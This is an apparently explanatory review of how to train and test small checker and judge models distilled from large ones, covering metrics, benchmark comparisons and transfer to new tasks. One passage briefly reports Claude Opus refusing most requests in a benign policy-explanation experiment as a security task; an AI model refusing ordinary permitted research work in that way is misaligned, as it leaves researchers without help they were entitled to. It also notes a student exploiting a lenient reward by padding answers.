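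For the 4-billion-parameter model, the single check raised scores on two mathematics competitions by an average of 4.9 points, and the three checks raised them by 8.4. On AIME, the difference between the two methods was 4.6 points averaged over ten runs, or between one and two of the 30 problems. Part of the three checks' lead may come from extra computation, since they take up to 20 model calls per solution, compared with five for the single check. On programming problems, training the model on its own unfiltered solutions made it worse, while training it on filtered ones improved it. Lee and Liang were training solvers, but someone training a checker could use the same checks to decide which solutions to label as right.

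### Keeping examples of errors being found

A filtered dataset can still contain too few errors. About half of the solutions in ThinkPRM's training set are wrong, but only 7.7% of the individual steps are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. A student that labeled every step correct would match 92.3% of the labels, so the trainer should count errors at the level the checker judges, whether steps or whole solutions.

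Planting errors in right solutions can produce more wrong ones, for example by changing "six pairs" to "twelve shoes" and recalculating the total. The trainer then knows where the error is and which question exposes it, without needing a teacher's judgement. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or may follow a pattern that the student learns to recognise, so the final test should use the generator's own mistakes.

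Another approach is to show the student how a model finds and fixes its own mistakes. *Project Aletheia* (Dixit, Liang and Telang, 2026) tried this with logic puzzles in which each variable must be true or false so that every constraint holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions in which it reached a contradiction, marked the conflict, undid a choice and tried again. A program confirmed that the final assignment solved the puzzle in 496 of 500 cases, but it didn't check the intermediate steps. In a well-designed comparison, one version of a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the full text and another trained on the same text with the conflicts and repairs removed.

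On 40 new puzzles, the student trained on repairs twice marked a conflict and changed its assignment, while the other student never did. Even if both students were equally likely to do this, there would be about a one in four chance that both cases came from the first student. The second student had also never seen the conflict marker in its training data, so its score of zero is unsurprising. Dixit and colleagues don't report how many puzzles either student solved.

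The paper includes part of a repair by the student. The student sets a variable to false because the first constraint requires it, finds that this violates the second constraint, and changes the variable to true. That seems to break the first constraint, so the student may have learned to imitate the form of a repair without learning how to make one. The program that checked the teacher's solutions could have settled this by counting how many of the student's repairs led to a solved puzzle.

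## Testing whether the small checker is as good as the large one

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A small checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right answers | 810 | 90 |
| 100 wrong answers | 20 | 80 |

The small checker gives the correct verdict on 890 answers, so it is 89% accurate. A checker that accepted everything would be 90% accurate but useless. The small checker is useful because only 20 of the 830 answers it accepts are wrong, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.4%. The drawback is that more than half of the 170 answers it flags are correct.

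Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, here 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on wrong answers and its accuracy on right ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}$$

As before, $r$ is the share of wrong answers flagged and $f$ is the share of right answers flagged. The small checker scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2, or 85%, and the checker that accepts every answer scores 50%.

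Precision depends on the generator as well as the checker. If the same checker read 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, it would flag 50 of the right answers and 400 of the wrong ones. Its precision would rise to 89%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also depends on the mix of answers, and on whether the target is right or wrong answers. In the first example, the small checker's F1 is 0.59 for finding wrong answers and 0.94 for finding right ones. Accepting every answer would give a slightly higher F1 for finding right answers, 0.95.

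Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare several models. If one generator makes 10 percentage points more errors than another, a judge with these error rates will flag only 7 points more of the worse generator's answers, because the judge multiplies every difference in error rate by $r - f$. Balanced accuracy increases as $r - f$ increases.

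Balanced accuracy isn't always the right measure for a checker that decides which answers to accept. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A misses 20 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B misses 36 and raises 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy, but B has the higher plain accuracy. A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights a missed violation about 11 times as heavily as a false alarm, because there are about 11 harmless responses for every violation. Anyone who knows how bad each kind of error is can choose better by looking at $r$ and $f$ separately.

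The number of wrong answers in the test limits how precisely it can compare the two checkers. If the small checker catches 80 of 100 wrong answers, its recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A large checker that caught 86% might be no better, and finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the two are equal.

### Agreement with the teacher

Counting how often a student's verdicts match the teacher's is an easy test, but it doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. Suppose the teacher is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the student agrees with it on 95. The student is right on 95 cases if all five disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes, and on 85 if they all fall on cases the teacher got right. If the disagreements are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, the student is right on about 86 cases on average. To tell these possibilities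 apart, the tester needs correct labels for at least the cases where the two disagree.

The classifier that Advani trained has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.87 on flawed reasoning, both measured against large models' labels. Even agreement with true labels can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

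Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two unrelated sets of verdicts would reach by chance. In the first example, 90% of the answers are right and the checker accepts 83%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.764. The observed agreement of 0.89 gives a kappa of 0.53, while a checker that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. Kappa still depends on the share of answers that are right, and the same checker would have a kappa of 0.70 if half of them were.

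### Small models that were only prompted

Most recent comparisons use small models with no special training as checkers. These comparisons show how well a student could check answers before distillation, and how much distillation would have to add.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) prompted 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best model, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave the correct verdict in 89.55% of 64,824 cases. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, scored 88.22%. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models.

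The evidence that the small checker is as good as the large one is weak. The researchers left out large proprietary judges because of cost, so there is no score to compare with 89.55%. The judges also saw the reference answer. On mathematics problems, that mostly reduces the task to comparing two final answers, which the researchers' own program did to produce the labels. The leading judges' scores of 92 to 97% on mathematics are also less impressive than they look. The two generators solved 95.45% and 82.49% of the GSM8K problems, so accepting every answer would have been about 89% accurate on that dataset.

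In another part of the study, Laddha and colleagues did use large models as the standard. They compared the small judges' ratings of conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of two models with 120 and 397 billion parameters. Phi-4-Reasoning had the highest rank correlation, 0.57, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order. Phi-4, the best judge of right and wrong answers, reached only 0.21. The small models therefore matched the large ones much less closely when judging overall quality than when comparing an answer with a key.

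Checking a citation is closer to real use, because the judge has a source but no answer key. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, took a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One claim, for example, calls the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Eight prompted models judged 624 pairs of claim and source, deciding whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Here are four of them:

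| Judge | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

GPT-5-mini did best on relevance, at about one twenty-third of the cost of Claude Opus. However, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, so accepting every source would give an F1 of 0.885, which is higher than six of the eight judges' scores. GPT-5-mini still has the highest kappa, but the relevance question was ambiguous because judges were also prompted to consider whether the source supported the claim. A judge could reasonably reject a page that was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. All eight judges rejected more sources than were marked irrelevant in the human-reviewed labels. Part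 of the gap between models may come from how strictly they interpreted the instruction.

The results on support are more informative, because only 18.4% of the claims (about 115) were supported, and accepting everything would give an F1 of 0.31. Claude Opus had the highest score, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap. With so few supported claims, the test could have missed a real difference. The judges rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, and their main fault was rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, rejected 47.0%.

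A small prompted model can probably check citations about as well as a large one. But Leung and colleagues tested only one document, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the six models that drafted the labels. A person reviewed every label and settled the 378 cases where the six disagreed. In those cases, GPT-5-mini also did best on relevance, and GPT-5.4-mini did best on support.

The gap is much wider when the judge has to work out for itself which answer is right. JudgeBench contains hard pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, on subjects such as mathematics and programming. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges on 350 of these pairs and on MT-Bench, where the judge has to predict which chatbot answer people preferred. The table gives kappa for some of the judges.

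| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 |

Qwen 3 8B looks only slightly worse than the best models on MT-Bench but is far behind them on JudgeBench. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models tested, beats the full-size GPT-5.4, so price and size are only rough guides to how well a model judges. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including both GPT-5.4 models and Gemini, which may have lowered their scores.

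Qwen 3 8B also had a strong position bias. On MT-Bench, where it was given each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Yet it gave almost the same verdicts when the same questions were repeated, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Swapping the order of the answers therefore reveals a bias that repetition alone would have missed.

Long proofs are harder still for small models. For Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and a step counted as wrong if it was false, poorly justified or built on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of the accuracies on right and wrong steps, from which one can recover the accuracies themselves:

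| Prompted checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95% | 67% | 81.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 54.3% |

All five checkers accept nearly every right step and differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they catch. Qwen3-8B accepts 62% of the wrong steps, but a test made up mostly of right steps would barely show this. The errors here come from being too lenient, whereas the judges in the citation study were too strict, so one can't correct every small checker by adjusting it in the same direction.

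Size alone doesn't explain these results either. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but does worse, probably because it isn't a reasoning model. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on right and wrong steps. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort attempts barely helped.

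### Small models trained to check

Trained checkers come closest to large models on claims that a document can settle. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 sets of such claims. *ThinknCheck* (2026) is the clearest case:

*ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on written reasoning followed by a verdict. The model's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1%. MiniCheck-7B, a trained checker seven times its size, scored 77.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only prompted, scored 77.2%, and GPT-4o scored 75.9%. These large models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show that a 1-billion-parameter checker is as good as the large models of 2026.

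The average also hides large differences in scores between the benchmark's 11 sets. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.1% on REVEAL but only 60.9% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. The checking system in *GauntletScore* (2026) scored 90.6% and 60.0% on the same two sets. Compared with one of the models it uses as readers, it scored 9.3 points higher on news summaries but 3.9 points lower on WiCE, another of the sets. Two checkers with the same average can therefore be good at different things, so a buyer should look at the sets that resemble the intended work.

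On mathematics, the result depends on the benchmark. ProcessBench asks a checker to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, large for a student, on more than 40,000 solutions marked by experts. It learned from written checks that came partly from stronger models, and the researchers kept only checks that located the error where the expert had. The table gives accuracy when the checker sees no reference answer and its verdict is the majority vote of eight checks. OPV-Bench is the same group's harder test.

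| Checker | ProcessBench: any error? | ProcessBench: which step? | OPV-Bench: any error? | OPV-Bench: which step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 95.8 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 71.9 |
| The same model before this training | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 96.2 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 96.0 | 83.2 | 71.7 | 56.9 |

On ProcessBench, the trained checker detects that a solution contains an error about as often as the larger models, though it is 2 to 4 points worse at locating the error. Wu, Kong and colleagues regard the benchmark as saturated for the easier task of detecting an error, because its solutions come from older models that make more elementary mistakes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) left ProcessBench out because newer benchmarks have much longer solutions.

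OPV-32B's lead on OPV-Bench is harder to interpret because its training data and the test come from the same annotation project. Even before this training, the 32-billion-parameter model located errors better than the two larger models. This suggests the scores partly reflect how closely what a model marks as an error matches what the annotators marked.

Hard2Verify is a more independent test, and trained checkers do badly on it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B learned to score steps from labels that partly came from a large model's judgements. Its balanced F1 for finding the first wrong step was 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32.5 on Hard2Verify, and GPT-5 scored 69.7 with prompting alone. Training has closed most of the gap on short solutions with elementary mistakes, but these older trained checkers remain far behind on proofs.

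### Does the checker judge the reasoning?

A checker can reach a correct verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answers. A checker that does this would accept the flawed solution to the shoes problem that reaches 360 by counting six single shoes. To test for this, the tester can give the checker that solution and a sound one with the same final answer. If it scores both about equally, it probably isn't judging the steps. The tester can also change only the last line of the sound solution to 720. A checker that follows the reasoning should accept every step before the last and locate the error there.

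Wu, Kong and colleagues used OPV-32B to estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in a widely used training set had faulty reasoning, although their final answers had passed a check.

Another test is to give the checker the reference answer. On ProcessBench, this lowered the untrained 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in locating errors from 75.8% to 64.7%, possibly because the model accepted solutions whose last line matched the reference. OPV-32B's accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.1%, so its training seems to have made it rely less on the final answer. On OPV-Bench, the reference answer helped both models.

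The checker's reasons need testing too, because it can reject a wrong solution by objecting to a sound step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts this as a separate mistake from false passes and false alarms. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs. That fell to 55.1% when its explanation and the location of the error also had to agree with the experts', so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on the wrong reasons. If one of the best models does this, testers should expect small students to do it too, and they can't detect it from the verdict alone.

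### Do its questions matter?

A checker that writes subquestions may not use them to reach its verdict. Because the checker writes the verdict after the questions, the tester can stop it before the verdict, delete or replace the questions, and let it continue. For the shoes problem, the replacements could be questions of similar length about a train journey. If, across many problems, the checker still rejects wrong answers like 720 and accepts right ones like 360 just as reliably, the content of its questions contributes little to its verdicts.

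Another test is to replace the student's questions with the teacher's. If the student then catches more wrong answers without raising more false alarms, its weakness is in asking questions. If its results don't change, it may be unable to answer good questions or use the answers, or its own questions may already have been good enough. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a similar design. A trained 8-billion-parameter model splits each claim into subclaims, and a separate 7-billion-parameter checker judges them. The paper also tests subclaims written by models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, which shows how much the source of the subclaims matters.

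Removing the questions from the training data is a different experiment, because it produces another model. In ART, the Asker trained without questions never called for a revision, but the balance of labels may explain that. *ThinknCheck* offers a cleaner comparison. Training on verdicts alone raised balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 57.5%, while training on reasoning and verdicts raised it to 78.1%. Prompting the untrained model to reason first lowered its accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. Training on written reasoning therefore helped a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the reasoning the verdict depends on.

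Pandit and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in an answer, either by naming it directly or by judging every step in turn, which is closer to answering a list of questions. When models judged every step, the first one they rejected counted as their answer. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 and gpt-oss-20B's from 45.3 to 57.8, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 34.3 to 29.1. More questions can make a weak checker worse, presumably because it answers too many of them wrongly. A fair comparison between a small checker and a large one should therefore let each use the format that suits it best, chosen on answers that aren't part of the final test.

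## Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

A small checker's tasks can differ from its training examples in subject, answer format or grading standard. For example, a checker may have learned to accept or reject solutions to grade-school word problems. The subject changes if it has to judge solutions to physics problems. The answer format changes if it has to say which of two solutions is better, or give one a mark from 1 to 5. The grading standard changes if it has to reject any solution that doesn't explain its steps, even when the answer is right. A large model can often adjust to a new task described in its prompt, but a small checker may have learned only habits that fit its training examples.

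### Finding the reasons for a decision

Transfer to a new subject is easiest to study where a program can score every answer exactly. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain the decisions of an access policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. The model sees one request and the decision, but never the rules. In each of its 30 turns, it can change some facts in the request and ask the policy to decide again, or name a set of facts and ask whether they are sufficient to force the decision. Its final answer should name the facts that forced the decision, and no others.

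This task is like the Asker's in ART because the model has to choose useful questions about a single case. But here the policy answers the questions and is always right, so a student can fail only by asking the wrong questions or misusing the answers.

A set of facts is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever the other facts are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any fact makes it insufficient. Suppose a policy blocks file transfers outside the company if the file contains passwords or the sender is an intern. A manager tries to send a file of passwords outside at night, and the policy blocks the transfer. The file's contents and destination are sufficient, because the transfer would be blocked whatever the sender or hour. If the hour is added, the set is still sufficient but no longer minimal. The destination alone is not sufficient, because the policy lets the manager send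 files without passwords outside.

The deletion algorithm finds such a set by starting with all the facts and trying to remove each one in turn:

| Fact it tries to remove | Facts it asks about | Sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hour, contents, destination | Yes | Drop the sender |
| Hour | Contents, destination | Yes | Drop the hour |
| Contents | Destination | No | Keep the contents |
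| Destination | Contents | No | Keep the destination |

It needs one question per fact and always ends with a minimal sufficient set. A simpler method is to change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes. That works for the manager but not for an intern who sends passwords outside. The intern's block would remain if only the contents were made harmless or only the sender were made senior, so only the destination would seem to matter.

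GlassGate, the policy used for most of the training, has nine rules about ten facts, and those facts can combine into 124,416 requests. On 64 test requests, changing one fact at a time gave an exact answer (one that is both sufficient and minimal) 52% of the time.

### What the student learned

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), on 2,000 written-out runs of the deletion algorithm on GlassGate requests. They trained two other students on 148 runs each, one on runs of the algorithm and the other on runs by two large models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers kept only the large models' runs that ended in an exact answer. They then tested the students on new GlassGate requests and on three public policies the students had never seen, which had three, seven and ten facts.

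The prompt for every model in the table included the same added instruction to keep removing facts from a sufficient set as long as it stays sufficient. The figures are percentages of 64 GlassGate requests and of 48 requests to the unseen policies (47 for Claude Haiku).

| Model | GlassGate: exact | GlassGate: sufficient | Unseen policies: exact | Unseen policies: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
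| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0 | 25 | 8 | 85 |
| Student, 2,000 algorithm runs | 92 | 98 | 48 | 94 |
| Student, 148 algorithm runs | 69 | 100 | 40 | 98 |
| Student, 148 large-model runs | 53 | 78 | 50 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 81 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

On GlassGate, the best student did at least as well as Haiku. It scored 11 points higher, but that is a difference of seven requests and could be chance. On the unseen policies, the student was exact less than half the time, even after training on 2,000 examples. Haiku was exact on about 60% of requests under those policies without the short added instruction, and on all 47 with it.

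Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the student's skill at reaching a sufficient set carried over, but its skill at shrinking the set did not. The 94% is weak evidence that the first skill carried over, because naming every fact in the request always gives a sufficient set. Untrained Qwen3-4B reached 85% on the unseen policies by naming about three facts too many. The trained student named 1.4 too many on average, compared with 0.4 on GlassGate.

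On GlassGate, the algorithm needs ten questions, and the students trained with it asked about ten. They still asked ten on the policy with only three facts, where three questions would be enough, and about fourteen on the policies with seven and ten facts. So they weren't just repeating a ten-question routine, but they hadn't learned to ask once about each fact either.

At 148 runs, the algorithm was clearly the better teacher on GlassGate. Each student was trained three times with different random seeds. The algorithm's students were exact on 69%, 88% and 97% of requests, and the large models' students on 53%, 41% and 36%. On the unseen policies, the large models' students did better, with 50%, 58% and 54% against 40%, 56% and 44% for the algorithm's students. The large models' students tended to name fewer facts, which helps when the right answer is short. But on the unseen policy with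 ten facts, they were never exact, while the algorithm's students were exact on 6 to 31% of requests.

Arunkumar and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a student on 80 runs of the algorithm on five public policies, including the three from the earlier test. The student was exact on 92% of requests to those policies but only 28% on GlassGate. GlassGate is harder than most of the public policies, and 80 runs is a small training set, so not all of the drop comes from the change of policy. But 28% is well below the 52% that comes from changing one fact at a time.

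Since a program can score every answer exactly, it can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers started from the large models' student because the best student already received nearly the full reward and had little left to learn from it. Their first reward gave too much credit for sufficiency, and the student began adding unnecessary facts. With a corrected reward, its exact answers on the GlassGate test rose from 53% to 56%, a difference of two requests. Its method changed far more. Before this training, it tried altered requests 3.5 times per case and asked about sufficiency 25.5 times. Afterwards, it spent all 30 turns asking about sufficiency. In a second run, from another copy of the student, exact answers fell to 6%. Both runs lasted only 25 steps, so longer training might have done better.

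These results come from one base model and a few dozen requests per test. The researchers trained only the two 148-run students more than once, and the algorithm's student varied by 28 points between seeds, more than several of the differences in the table. The comparison with large models rests mainly on Haiku, because Claude Opus refused most of the requests as a security task and Claude Sonnet often replied in prose when the test required a fixed format. The gap between 48% and 100% on the unseen policies is too wide for the small sample to explain, but it is unclear how far other students would fall.

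### New subjects

Those experiments changed only the subject and kept the tools, the format and the definition of a right answer the same. In ordinary judging, the smallest change of subject is a new question from the same source. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on judgements written by GPT-4o. Each judge had to pick the right answer from a pair, and the pair counted only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for the 24-billion-parameter judge that was trained to prefer GPT-4o's correct judgements over its incorrect ones. All the answers it judged were new, even when the questions came from its training set.

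| Questions | Before training | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | about 38 | 79.1 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 academic and professional fields) | about 37 | 59.2 | 55.8 |

In Singh and colleagues' tests, about three quarters of the gain in mathematics carried over to new questions, as did almost nine tenths of the gain on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that trained judges struggle with new questions, but these figures support a milder reading. When the same model only imitated GPT-4o's correct judgements, it lost just 2.4 points on new mathematics questions, but it had learned much less and scored only 47.7%, so the drop may have been small because it had little to lose.

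Writing out reasoning before the verdict may help checkers handle bigger changes of subject, but it doesn't do so reliably. The mathematics checkers that Khalifa and colleagues trained this way beat score-only checkers on physics and programming, though both tests were small. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many judges on When2Call, a benchmark about using software tools. Two judges from the RM-R1 family, which write long reasoning first, scored 19.9% and 23.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 46.9% and 54.3% on JudgeBench under the same both-orders rule. An open model with 20 billion parameters and no special training as a judge scored 61.3% on When2Call.

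The skill of writing criteria may carry over more easily. *GenRubric* (2026) trained models to write rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer, and tested them on professional fields absent from their training. After training, all three models' rankings of answers were closer to those produced by experts' rubrics. This is consistent with the results for Wu and colleagues' decomposers, which kept part of their gain on a new dataset. But the GenRubric test ranked only three answers per task, and beating an untrained model is easier than matching a large one.

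### New answer formats

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters on one another's tests. Each judge did about as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its own test. Their performance fell most when the format changed. In the first test in this table, the judge picks the better of two answers. In the second, it marks a single answer, and the table shows how well its marks correlate with reference marks.

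| Judge | Format it trained on | Choosing between two: accuracy | Marking one: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Two answers | 82.4% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Two answers | 66.4% | 0.42 |
| Prometheus-13B | One answer | 24.6% | 0.86 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 77.8% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2% | 0.74 |

When asked to choose between two answers, Prometheus was right only 24.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when Huang, Qu and colleagues had it mark each answer separately and compared the marks. So the form of the request caused part of the problem, but its marks were also either too coarse to separate the answers or not accurate enough. GPT-4 wrote the reference verdicts for both tests, which favours GPT-4 and the judges trained on its labels.

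Auto-J, the only one of the four trained on both formats, handled both reasonably well. It also learned from human labels and is larger than two of the others, so its training formats may not fully explain the result.

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained judges called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, on 2.5 million examples in five formats: choosing between two answers, finding wrong steps, marking a single answer, and deciding whether an answer is correct with or without a reference. Many of the examples covered mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. FARE-20B scored 84.4 on ProcessBench, and GPT-5 scored 84.6. On a hard test of comparing answers with a reference, FARE-20B scored 85.1% and GPT-5 scored 90.5%.

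These results show that a small trained judge can handle more than one format. They don't show that FARE could handle a sixth format, because every format in the tests was also in its training. FARE's advantage over other models depends on the task. FARE-20B beat GPT-5 on When2Call, by 76.7% to 75.8%, after training on tool-use examples that included deliberately corrupted function calls. On the hard reasoning questions of JudgeBench, it scored 64.3%, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5 and 59.4% for the model it was built from.

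### New grading standards

To apply a new standard, a judge model must follow instructions that describe it. Huang, Qu and colleagues tested Auto-J with special instructions to judge only whether answers were factually correct, and again with its usual general instructions. Its accuracy on three kinds of text was 58.3%, 53.1% and 63.1% with the special instructions and slightly higher with the usual ones. The researchers conclude that Auto-J had lost its general ability to follow instructions, but in their safety test, special instructions raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. GPT-4 was more accurate on all four tests, scoring 98.8% on safety.

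Judges can also learn a standard their trainers didn't intend. On four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer was better written, the fine-tuned judges picked the right answer only 17 to 47% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 scored 64 to 77%. The fine-tuned judges had apparently learned to reward fluent or detailed writing.

More recently, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) trained a judge, RubriX, on 2,284 criteria. It compares an answer with a written description of each grade and picks the closest match, without generating any text. On 6,749 judgements with criteria that were not in its training data, RubriX was right 75.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, scored 49.8% when prompted, and Jev, a commercial judge, scored 57.1%.

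But those criteria came from the same sources as the training data, and about three quarters of the judgements came from a dataset that GPT-4 had generated. Of eight sets of human judgements from other sources, Jev was the most accurate on six and the prompted Qwen3-8B on two. RubriX was within about 5 points of Jev on most of the sets, but 14 points behind on a checklist for legal answers. Applying a familiar kind of standard in new wording is evidently much easier than applying a standard from a different source. The company that built RubriX published these unfavourable results itself, so the test is probably less biased towards RubriX than most tests would be.

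### How failure shows

The score on the original test set doesn't show whether a checker still works when its tasks change, because the test still uses the old questions and format. A high score there can also come from a shallow skill. Huang, Qu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of the size of JudgeLM, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, where JudgeLM scored 82.4%.

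An earlier warning that the skill may not carry over is a model that follows the same routine whatever the task. The students that asked ten questions about a three-fact policy did this, as did JudgeLM and PandaLM, which kept to their old output format when asked to explain before deciding. The simplest test is to change the instructions so that the right verdict also changes. For example, a judge that usually names the better of two answers could be asked to name the worse one. If it names the same answer as before, it isn't following the new instructions.

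A model's reasoning can sound convincing even when its conclusions don't follow from its evidence. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on written-out solutions to puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. In one attempt, the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded on the same line that nothing matched. Its arithmetic was right on at least 97% of lines, but its conclusions about which options to rule out were right only 16 to 57% of the time. The test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles, so the model had failed to learn the skill in the first place. A tester can look for the same problem on a new task by reading a sample of the checker's reasoning and counting how often each conclusion follows from the evidence beside it.

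The most direct sign that a checker is working less well is falling agreement with human labels on new cases. If a checker agreed with human labels 90% of the time at launch, 100 newly labelled cases will usually reveal a fall to 80% but often miss a fall to 86%. Agreement can also fall because the generator gets fewer answers right, even if the checker hasn't changed. Testers should therefore track false passes and false alarms separately.

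### What helps

Mixed training has the most support, as long as the mixture covers the later work. FARE and Auto-J both handled several formats after training on them. There is less evidence that a mixture prepares a checker for tasks outside it. The student in the reverse experiment trained on five policies and still did badly on a sixth, though five small policies are a narrow mixture. FARE also had far more data than the judges it beat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on a single task and another copy on many, with the same number of examples, and then try both on a task that neither had seen.

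Training can also vary the model that uses the student's criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) trained rubric writers with five small judges instead of one, then gave their rubrics to Qwen3-8B, which was not among the five. Qwen3-8B scored 66.1% on JudgeBench with rubrics from the best of these writers, compared with 63.4% with rubrics from a writer trained with a single judge. On a second benchmark, it scored slightly lower, 61.9% against 62.4%. Training with several judges might ease the problem Zenkner and colleagues found, that a decomposer needed retraining for every new solver, but the gain is small and uneven.

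If the new task is known, a modest number of examples from it may be enough. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs of programming answers, and its accuracy at judging the quality of software tests rose by 10.5 points. In the reverse experiment, 80 runs of the algorithm reached 92% on the five policies those runs covered. In both cases, reliable labels were easy to get, which is usually not true for a new grading standard.

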